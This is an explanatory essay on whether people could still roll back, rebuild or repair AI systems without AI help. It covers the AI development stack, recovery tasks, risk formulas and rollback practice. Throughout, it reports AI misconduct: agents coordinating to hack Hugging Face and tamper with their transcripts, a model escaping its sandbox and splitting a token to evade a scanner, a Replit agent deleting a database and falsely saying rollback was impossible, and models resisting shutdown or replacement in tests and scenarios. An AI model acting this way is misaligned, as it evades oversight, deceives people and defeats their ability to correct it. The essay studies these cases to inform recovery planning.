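# Whether people could still roll back, rebuild or repair AI systems without AI help

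## What the AI development stack contains and who builds it now

The AI development stack consists of the chips, data centres, system software, training code, data and tests used to make and run large AI models, such as the ones behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also includes the people and AI agents who operate these components. An agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It edits files, runs programs, reads the results and carries on. People wrote nearly all the software in the stack for most of the field's history, but by the second half of 2026 AI models were writing most of the new code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of the research.

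Suppose a company discovers a serious hidden fault in its newest model, or discovers that an outsider, an insider or an AI system has compromised the stack, altering it so that nobody can trust it any longer. Could people fix the problem without relying on the systems they have reason to doubt? Some fear that people are losing the ability to do this. Others reply that saved models, records, older models and independent developers keep recovery possible.

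Something similar has already happened on a small scale at OpenAI. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026) reports that the company discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down the container service it used for training (containers are sealed-off environments in which programs run), then restored it with significant new restrictions. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the break-in that prompted the pause. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work on security tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The attempted tampering matters here because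 recovery depends on records.

### The layers of the stack

The bottom layer of the stack is the chips, which do the arithmetic. Developers train models on many thousands of specialised processors, in data centres with fast networks, cooling and a large electricity supply. Rebuilding this layer from nothing would take years and require chip designs, fabrication plants, memory makers and construction crews. Chan and colleagues contrast hardware, whose improvement depends on years-long manufacturing and building cycles, with software, which a company can put to work almost at once. A bad model does not usually ruin the chips it ran on, so recovery at this layer mostly means keeping the hardware and checking that nobody has altered the firmware, the low-level software stored on the devices.

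System software sits above the chips and makes a hall full of processors usable as one computer. It includes operating systems, drivers, compilers that translate programmers' code into machine instructions, and schedulers that assign jobs to machines. It also includes kernels, which here means small, heavily optimised programs that each perform one calculation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. AI models now write some of these kernels. A plain kernel gives nearly the same answer as a finely tuned one, but more slowly, so a team that lost its best kernels could still train a model if it had the extra time and chips. To rebuild this layer, a team needs source code, a compiler it trusts, the chip maker's documentation and engineers who know the hardware.

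Training code runs the learning process. It spreads the model over the chips, feeds in data, measures the error in the model's predictions and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The weights are the numbers a model has learned, and together with the right software they are enough to run it. At intervals the code saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, sometimes with the extra state needed to resume training. Anyone recreating this layer would need the program files, the settings of each run (the model's size, the pace of learning, the order of the data) and ideally the reasons behind those settings. Some of what they need is tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and the written record leaves out. For instance, an experienced engineer may recognise whether a sudden jump in the error is harmless or means the run is failing.

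Most of the data is text from web pages, books and code, which programs clean, strip of duplicates and cut into tokens, the word fragments that models process. Developers add examples written by people or by models, and training environments, in which a model attempts simulated workplace tasks or coding problems and software grades the results. AI already played a large part in this layer in July 2025, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers were using models as judges on a massive scale to filter training data, to train for safety and to grade solutions. One participant from a leading company had used AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone.

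Developers keep much of this material. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, they buy environments once and reuse them for later models, and they also train on saved logs of earlier runs. Newer models are therefore trained partly on the work of older ones. The record of which models, data and code went into which later models is called the lineage. A stored data set can be used without the model that helped make it, but a team that had to recreate the data would need that model, a substitute, or a very large number of people. If the model that wrote or judged the data was faulty, the stored data may be faulty too.

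Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which is fluent but hard to direct. Mid-training then adds selected material, much of it synthetic reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training code strengthens whatever led to success. According to 张's Chinese-language account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that mid-training alone brings a model about 80% of the way to the final version. He was speaking in an interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, added that the later stages need large teams because people have to judge how a model should behave in a great many situations.

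The training pipeline is the full sequence of programs and data that turns raw text and tasks into a finished model. Running it again requires every layer of the stack beneath it, the human judgements it uses or a record of them, and time. Training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

Tests provide evidence of what a model can do and how it behaves. To rebuild them, a team needs the tasks, a way to grade the answers, and results from earlier models for comparison. If a suspect model wrote the tests or graded the answers, a pass is weak evidence. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for its users. A saved model is a file of numbers that cannot answer requests without serving software, which loads the weights onto chips, groups requests so that the hardware does not sit idle, and sends back the answers. To rebuild this software, a team needs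 the source code, the exact design of the model, and kernels that fit the chips.

### Four recovery tasks and two conditions

"Recovery" can mean any of four jobs:

- To roll back is to return to an earlier version of a model, program or system. This takes a restore point, the saved version that the team chooses to return to, and some reason to think that the fault came later.
- To rebuild is to recreate software or infrastructure from trusted sources, without reusing suspect parts.
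- To retrain is to run the training pipeline again and produce new weights.
- To repair is to find and correct a fault while keeping the rest of the system.

These four jobs need very different resources. A rollback depends almost entirely on what somebody saved and takes only modest skill. Repair depends mostly on someone understanding the broken system, since even perfect backups don't show where a bug is. Rebuilding and retraining need a lot of both saved material and skill. A real incident would probably require several of the four in turn. For example, a company might roll back within hours to keep its service running, rebuild the compromised machines over the following weeks, and only then decide whether it had to retrain.

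It also matters what help people may use. In unaided recovery, people use ordinary software (compilers, search tools, version histories) but no AI model. In aided recovery, they may also use AI that is not itself suspect, such as an older model from before the fault or one from an unconnected developer. Unaided recovery is harder, and it would be needed only if no trustworthy model were left. Much of the disagreement about the fallback arises because people have different combinations of task and help in mind. Someone who doubts that a company could retrain its best model unaided and someone who is confident that it could roll back with the help of last year's model may both be right.

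### How much of the work AI does today

The most quoted figures are for code, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collect the companies' own statements in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged (accepted into its shared codebase) as of May 2026. Chan and colleagues note that this share was in the low single digits in January 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure of 80% for OpenAI in an interview. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's is for merged code, Google's is for new code and OpenAI's is a remark in an interview. They also leave out the parts of AI development other than writing code.

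Anthropic has also tried to measure the job as a whole, using an automation scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher, so AI collaborated without leading in roughly two thirds of it. Leading, on this scale, means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Chan and colleagues describe the work Claude led as completed autonomously under high-level supervision, which sounds more hands-off than a definition in which the person still corrects the course. However, Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition does not require that person to understand the output.

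OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, regardless of what the agent produced. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and by August technical help and the monitoring of training runs had also grown notably. High-level planning remained a very small share. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

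On November 18 OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), this one subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main numbers. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone.

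From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% of tasks that involved writing code for serving models. Tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in also fall outside that 25%, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) overstates the result when it describes agents as failing 75% of the serving tasks. The gap still matters for recovery, because serving code is needed to make a rolled-back model available to users again, and engineers are evidently still much involved in writing it. Anyone retraining a model would also have to monitor the training run, which people can now mostly hand over to agents.

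People still outperform AI at some other tasks. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Debugging is the core of repair. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

All these figures measure who does the work, not whether people could still do it without AI. An engineer who lets an agent write 80% of the code might or might not be able to write all of it, more slowly. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI asked its researchers a hypothetical question about what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount. This suggests that the researchers value the agents highly, but they might still be able to work without them.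 Direct evidence would come from a recovery drill, in which a team restores or rebuilds a system under set conditions while somebody times and grades the result.

Bodkin and colleagues quote several statements by laboratory staff that bear somewhat more directly on people's ability to do the work themselves. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that people are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and admitted to barely looking at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read the first one's output, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and the employee realizes they have lost track of the work.

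Researchers at OpenAI are also asking colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements to its systems. Staff report anecdotally that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure.

These few people are talking mostly about their habits, and people who don't read code may still be able to. Selsam, however, speaks of lost ability. This is one researcher's impression, but it deserves some weight because Selsam works inside the process and has no obvious reason to exaggerate. The habit, at least, seems to extend beyond these few people. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line of code fell as the volume of code grew.

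## The argument that lost skill removes the fallback, and the main replies

The fear that lost skill removes the fallback rests on six premises:

1. Serious failures or compromises of AI systems will sometimes occur.
2. Some of them end only when people discard the systems in use.
3. The replacements must come from a stack that does not depend on what people discarded.
4. As AI takes over the work, people lose the ability to supply such replacements themselves.
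5. If nobody can supply them, people must either keep using suspect systems or do without.
6. Both of those can be disastrous.

If all six hold, lost skill can turn a survivable failure into a disaster.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, few people would dispute premise 1. But OpenAI dealt with that incident through restrictions and a short pause, so premise 2 needs a worse kind of failure. Chan and colleagues describe one in which a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of its successors. If such a model wrote part of the next model's training data, deleting the first model would leave the fault in the second. The team would have to go back to a point before the bad model began to contribute, and it could not safely use that model to build the replacement, which is the reason for premise 3.

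Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, raise premise 4 as a possibility: people who do less of the research could lose the expertise to find and fix problems. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that companies which replace staff with AI may maintain their output while losing the capacity to recover, and often learn this only when something breaks. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that switching the AI off does not bring the skill back, and calls the lasting loss "capability debris". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and individuals stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so the loss can start before AI does the work. These arguments are based on automation in general, and none of the papers measures whether AI engineers have lost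 any skill yet.

### What the chance of recovery is worth

A simple formula shows how much depends on recovery. Let p be the chance, in a given year, of a failure that forces people to discard their current systems. Let r be the chance that they then find a trustworthy replacement in time. A is the harm if they do, and B is the harm if they don't. Then:

expected loss = p × [r × A + (1 − r) × B]

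B is the harm that results from the choice in premise 5. If leaders choose well, B is the harm from keeping the suspect systems or the harm from doing without them, whichever is smaller.

The numbers below are invented and show only how the formula behaves. In both examples, p is 2% and A is 10 units of harm, while B varies.

| Chance of recovery (r) | Expected yearly loss if B = 1,000 | Expected yearly loss if B = 50 |
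|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 10.10 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 18.02 | 0.92 |

If the chance of recovery falls from 90% to 10%, the expected loss rises by almost 16 units a year when B is 1,000, but by less than one when B is 50. Each percentage point lost from r adds p × (B − A) ÷ 100 to the expected annual loss, so the ability to recover matters only to the extent that failing to recover is worse than recovering. Someone who thinks people could manage quite well without AI should therefore worry much less about lost skill, even if they agree that the skill is disappearing.

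Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject calculations of this kind in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have records of many similar accidents, and poker players can work from an exact model of the game. Forecasters of AI risk have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The harms are just as uncertain as the probabilities. This is a good reason not to put real numbers into the formula and report the result. But whatever the exact numbers, a better chance of recovery still lowers the expected loss as long as B is larger than A.

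The qualifier "in time" also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, notes that failing to recover so far does not prove that the loss is permanent. A company that cannot rebuild its systems in a month might do it in three years, and how bad that delay is depends on what happens in the meantime.

### Why a costly recovery delays the decision

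A costly recovery does harm even before anyone attempts it, because it gives leaders a reason to put off switching a suspect system off.

Evidence against an AI system will often build up gradually. Suppose leaders think there is a chance q that their system is compromised, and that a compromised system would do harm D. Leaving it on has an expected harm of q × D. Switching it off costs C in lost work, lost customers and a replacement, whether or not the suspicion is correct. Leaders who weigh only these two amounts will switch it off once q is greater than C ÷ D. To use invented numbers again, if D is 1,000 and C is 50, the threshold is 5%. If C is 400 because nobody knows how to rebuild the system, the threshold is 40%. While leaders wait, the system keeps producing code and training data, so more of the stack becomes suspect and C rises further.

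Competition raises C further, since a company that switches off alone falls behind its rivals. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to make developers automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects on oversight. Kulveit and colleagues think that companies that keep strict human oversight could become uncompetitive altogether.

The little evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. The high value that OpenAI's researchers place on their best coding agents suggests that C is already high for them. But the company did interrupt its own work after the compromise in July, perhaps because it expected to resume soon. An easy fallback also has a drawback, since leaders who trust it may use riskier systems.

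### A return to older models in a scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe leaders facing this decision in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast. They write that much of it is guesswork. It therefore cannot show whether a recovery would work, but it is useful for seeing what one might involve.

In the story, a leading American company, OpenBrain, relies on a model named Agent-4 for its research and cybersecurity. In September 2027, staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The safety team wants to suspend it, bring back its predecessor, Agent-3, and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system. The executives hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. After a leak to the press, a committee of company and government representatives votes on what to do, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race"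 ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor to serve its own purposes, and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess, but the company does not shut Agent-4 down immediately. It first cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies saved a week or more apart until their answers contradict each other. It then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models, such as Agent-3, to carry on the work. For its next model, Safer-1, the company goes back further, starting from the pretraining of Agent-2 and leaving out a form of internal memory that people cannot read.

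OpenBrain's setback is large but not ruinous. Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times faster, while Safer-1 makes it barely 20 times faster. OpenBrain has lost its lead by December, but by January 2028 a further model, Safer-2, roughly matches what Agent-4 could do in October. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can generally follow its reasoning and so can catch it plotting.

According to a footnote, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because "unassisted humans have little chance of keeping up" and the company thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. So the recovery ignores premise 3. If Agent-4 had shaped Safer-1 the way it shapes its successor in the race ending, OpenBrain would have rebuilt the fault. A similar problem arises in the race ending, where OpenBrain would like a cheaper, smarter version of Agent-3 to monitor the newer models. Agent-3 does not understand the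 techniques for making one, and asking the newer models for help would defeat the purpose of monitoring them. The old weights survive in this story, but people would need the models they distrust to improve on them.

The slowdown also concentrates power. The President effectively shuts down the projects of the five trailing American AI companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says a good recovery must preserve people's ability to change course later, so by its standard this recovery would be inadequate. Kokotajlo and colleagues endorse slowing down over racing, but they do not recommend this ending and reject many of the choices in both endings.

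### Saved models and other developers

Recovery may take much less skill than premise 4 suggests. A rollback needs only a few people who can load a sound earlier model, even if they couldn't recreate it. Some developers have promised to keep the weights of their old models. Even in the OpenBrain story, restarting Agent-3 is the easy part.

This reply is strong when the fault is recent and the older model is good enough for the work. It is weaker when the fault may go back several generations, or when the older model depends on services that have since changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that recovery depends on surviving people, resources, knowledge and institutions, and that having a plan does not guarantee any of these.

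The word "nobody" gives premise 5 a different weakness, because one competent group anywhere in the world would make the premise false. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think there are many. In their 2025 essay, they write that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that models whose weights anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. They are arguing that governments could not keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, and recovery after a failure is not their subject. Still, if many groups can build a technology, the world is unlikely to lose it through one company's mistake.

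But the group must also be willing to help, have enough chips, and be able to deliver before the harm is done. It must also be independent, because if its engineers rely on the suspect model, or trained their own model on its output, they may have the same problem as the company they are trying to rescue. Independent developers could also fall behind. Toner and colleagues think the gap between the leading companies' models and public ones may grow if automated research speeds itself up inside those companies. An open model months behind today's best would be a good substitute for many purposes, but one the equivalent of ten years behind might not be.

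Having ten groups that could rebuild a model would also be much safer than having a single surviving one. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm, and want to spread defences across society because anything that relies on one chokepoint is brittle. The same reasoning applies to recovery. The consolidation in the slowdown ending therefore looks worse, because it closes five companies that could have supplied a replacement if Safer-1 had gone wrong.

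### Whether people could do without AI

Losing the ability to build new AI would not in itself be a catastrophe. People ran hospitals, power grids and governments without large language models until a few years ago. If sound existing models kept running, the world would lose only future improvements. People who want AI development to stop might welcome this outcome, since nobody could build a stronger model and no treaty would be necessary.

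Losing these skills would be disastrous only if society depended on AI systems that it could no longer trust or run. So far, dependence on AI seems limited outside the AI companies. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the writer Derek Thompson that AI has affected the labour market slowly, with unemployment below 5% and employment rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures are consistent with a society that could cope with switching off most of its AI, but they are weak evidence of it, since a company can employ as many people as before and still be unable to work without AI.

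Kulveit and colleagues expect this to change. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work, and that this protection weakens as AI replaces that work. Companies and governments that hold back from using AI risk losing out to those that don't. Humans could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence without any single system failing or anyone declaring an emergency. In the table, this is a move from the column where B is 50 towards the one where B is 1,000.

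*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a related one, objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI broke down and nobody could rebuild it, that progress would be dramatically interrupted. The two fears are therefore not fully consistent, because Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about AI that keeps working, while the fallback argument is about AI that stops working or that people must stop using. Both fears include the claim that dependence makes it hard to turn back.

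Opponents of AI also might not get the pause they hoped for. Losing the ability to build new systems does not switch off the ones already running, which remain dangerous if they are suspect. And a country that gave up its AI while its rivals or criminal hackers kept theirs would be much worse off than one in a world without AI. Cybersecurity defenders already face this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to adopt AI, which is probably good advice, but defenders who follow it will find it harder to do without AI later.

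### Failures that skill would not reverse

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, describes a failure from which even highly skilled people could not recover. In this "unrecoverable alignment failure", a very capable misaligned system resists correction and prevents its own replacement, so people can no longer revert to an earlier model, retrain or pause. In Lermen's illustration, the system disables its monitors and gives researchers false data. It then obtains money and rents computers elsewhere, so that shutting down one data centre no longer stops it. Next it breaks into other AI companies and slows their work, and finally it secures its own electricity and maintenance. Lermen says that automating the supply chain for robots would take abilities that current models lack, and expects that developers can revert, retrain or pause in current practice.

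In this sketch, the obstacle is the system's resistance, not lost skill. Good backups and experienced engineers are little help to a company that no longer controls its machines. The sketch also gives reason to doubt that one competent group would be enough, because the system targets the other groups too.

Human skill could still matter for noticing the problem early. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time researchers could read only about 100 million words, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. People also tend to stop checking a process that has worked well. If staff cannot tell when a fault began, they cannot choose a safe restore point, however many checkpoints they have saved. So a company should want people who understand its systems even if it never expects them to rebuild anything by hand.

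### Where the experts part ways

Lermen cites interviews by Field and colleagues in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers can share this concern without believing that people will lose their fallback. Participants in the CSET workshop also disagreed about how far automation would go. Toner and colleagues describe four views of the future from the workshop, each with different implications for premise 4.

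In the "explosion" scenario, AI does a growing share of the research, each advance speeds up the next, and human involvement and understanding fall towards zero. People would then almost certainly lose their skills. In the "fizzle" scenario, automation also spreads, but the models soon stop improving. People might still lose skills, but they would be trying to replace much less powerful systems, and other developers would have time to catch up.

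The "Amdahl's law" picture is named after a rule in computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps little if the other parts stay slow. In this picture, AI might write the code and run the experiments while people still devise research programmes and operate the data centres. In the "expanding pie" picture, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. Both keep people closely involved, but not necessarily in writing code and running experiments, which are a large part of what rebuilding and retraining require. A company could have many people who are excellent at choosing research directions and very few who could restart a broken training run. The division of labour at OpenAI already looks a little like this.

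The participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and deserved preparation now, and the workshop report suggests drawing up emergency "break-glass" plans in advance. Chan and colleagues also want emergency plans for a loss of control, along with ways to pause particular AI research workloads. A pause gives people time, but someone must then be able to fix or replace the system.

Toner and colleagues also warn that new data may not settle which picture is correct, because each camp can explain away results that contradict it. A recovery drill could answer the narrower question of whether people can still restore a particular system.

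## Rolling back to an earlier model

Rolling back takes only modest skill, but it involves more than loading an old file. In order, the team has to:

1. Stop the suspect model, remove its access to code, data and machines, and keep its weights and logs as evidence.
2. Date the fault, which may have entered the stack long before anyone noticed it.
3. Choose a restore point from before that date.
4. Restore the older model together with the software it needs.
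5. Check everything that the suspect model made or changed.
6. Decide when to move forward again.

### A rollback that took a day

OpenAI carried out a simple rollback in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

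OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had recognized the problem from user feedback and its own monitoring. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

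The checks before release had missed the fault. The automated tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the new version, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The best early warning came from people who knew how the model should behave, so even a simple rollback may depend on some human skill.

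Almost everything else favoured OpenAI. The fault was a few days old, staff knew which update had introduced it, and the previous version had been running until that week. OpenAI also hadn't had time to build much on the faulty version. A company that didn't notice a fault for months would have none of these advantages.

### Stopping the suspect model

Engineers naturally want to understand a fault before they interrupt a service. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 partly because its staff searched for a fault while the system was still running. On August 1, its automated order router sent millions of orders to the market over about 45 minutes in response to just 212 customer orders. According to the US financial regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident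 and needed clear rules about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Before the market opened, Knight's software had sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

An AI developer needs the same kind of rule, written in advance, about who may switch off a model and how much evidence they need. Stopping is easiest while few people use the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it had also got around the limits on its access in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught.

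In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it ran in, and then published its work on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running, so that the scanner could not detect the whole token. OpenAI found these problems because it was monitoring a small group of users, and it paused access before giving the model to more people.

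Staff should not rely on a suspect model for advice about recovery. In July 2025, during a freeze on all changes, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack reported that the recovery took a couple of hours.

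It is unclear whether the agent made this up or lacked the information. Either way, Lemkin would have lost recoverable data by believing it, because the saved copy still existed. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback covered database changes, so a person who doubted the agent and knew where to look could have found the right answer without AI.

A capable model might also resist its replacement. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline. The model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but it turned to "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other option. These tests don't show that a model would sabotage a real rollback, but they are a good reason to keep a suspect model away from the tools used to replace it.

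### Dating the fault

A fault may enter the stack months before it visibly changes a model's behaviour, and people may take months more to notice the change. They need to restore a version from before the fault entered, and the date they discovered the problem is little help in choosing one.

Staff can look for the start of a fault in two ways. Version histories may show when somebody changed a data filter or a reward signal. Separately, once staff have a test that reveals the fault, they can run it on each saved older model to see which one first shows it. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) suggest examining saved checkpoints this way in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of safety risks that persist as AI systems are updated. They also warn that a newly discovered failure may have existed in earlier versions. If the old tests didn't look for it, their clean results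 don't show when it began.

OpenAI met a harmless version of this problem when its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins too often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the company launched GPT-5.1. A reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality caused this by accidentally favouring metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

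OpenAI retired the personality in March, after the launch of GPT-5.4, and removed the reward signal. It also filtered words for such creatures out of its training data. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and employees who tested the new model noticed the same habit. The quirk was easy to see, but it still persisted through several releases before anyone could explain it. It would probably be harder to tell when a fault began if an attacker or a misaligned model had hidden it on purpose.

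### Choosing a restore point

Suppose a developer finishes model A in month 0, B in month 4, C in month 8 and D in month 12. In month 3 somebody corrupts the filter that removes unreliable or harmful text from the training data. In month 13 staff discover a flaw in D and trace it to the filter, but only A was finished before the filter was corrupted.

Suppose also that the length of the tasks models can do, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months.

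| Model | Month finished | Finished before the filter was corrupted? | Length of tasks it can do, compared with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes | One eighth |
| B | 4 | No | One quarter |
| C | 8 | No | One half |
| D | 12 | No | Same |

Three doublings separate A from D, so A handles tasks an eighth as long. If D can do 16 hours of skilled work, A can do two. More generally, if task length doubles every d months, a model that is t months older handles tasks 2^(−t/d) times as long. This ratio depends heavily on the pace of progress. If the doubling time were seven months, A could still do tasks about 30% as long as D's, but if it were three months, only about 6% as long.

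A rollback loses much less if the fault is discovered early. If staff had found the corrupted filter in month 5, they would have gone back from B to A and lost only one doubling. Each further generation before discovery halves what remains after the rollback.

Good records might let the developer restore B instead of A, which can only handle tasks half as long. B was finished only a month after somebody corrupted the filter, so much of its training probably took place before that. If the lineage shows that all of B's data went through the filter before month 3, then B is sound. Without that record, the developer has to assume that some of the data went through the corrupted filter.

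The company needs to know who or what corrupted the filter as well as when, because the date alone doesn't prove that A is sound. A was the newest model in month 3, so agents running on A may have made the change. A may still be usable if they did it by mistake, but if they did it deliberately, the fault began in A and the company has to go back further.

### Whether the restore point still exists

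A restore point is useful only if somebody kept it long enough. Replit now keeps a continuous history of its customers' live databases for seven days by default, or up to 28 days on some plans. A customer who notices a fault eight days after it began may have nothing sound left in that history. The developer in the example needs a copy that is 13 months old.

Anthropic has publicly promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models and of "all models that are deployed for significant internal use moving forward". The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The Decoder reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, includes the same pledge for deployed models.

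If Anthropic were the developer in the example, its promise would cover A as long as the company had released it or made significant internal use of it. The promise covers only the weights. Anthropic does not promise to keep the serving software, the training data, or intermediate checkpoints from training. It also does not promise to test regularly that an old model still runs, to restore one within a set time, or to arrange for someone else to keep the weights if the company closes. It may do some of these things anyway. Anthropic said it made the promise because of the needs of users and researchers, the possible welfare of the models, and the risk that models behave badly to avoid being shut down; it did not list recovery from a compromise as a reason.

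A developer can preserve a model without keeping it in service. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the models customers can still use. In early December 2026, the oldest models in ordinary service were dated October and November 2025, and one of them was due to retire in January. A model as old as A would therefore be close to leaving service or already archived.

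Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The model came out in March 2024, so an AI company can keep a model running for more than two years. Anthropic has not committed to doing this for every model.

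A company must also protect its archive, because an attacker who can alter the saved weights can put a fault into the restore point. A simple precaution is to compute a digital fingerprint of each file when saving it and store the fingerprint where neither the model nor most staff can reach it. If the fingerprint still matches years later, nobody has changed the file, though the model may already have been faulty when the company saved it.

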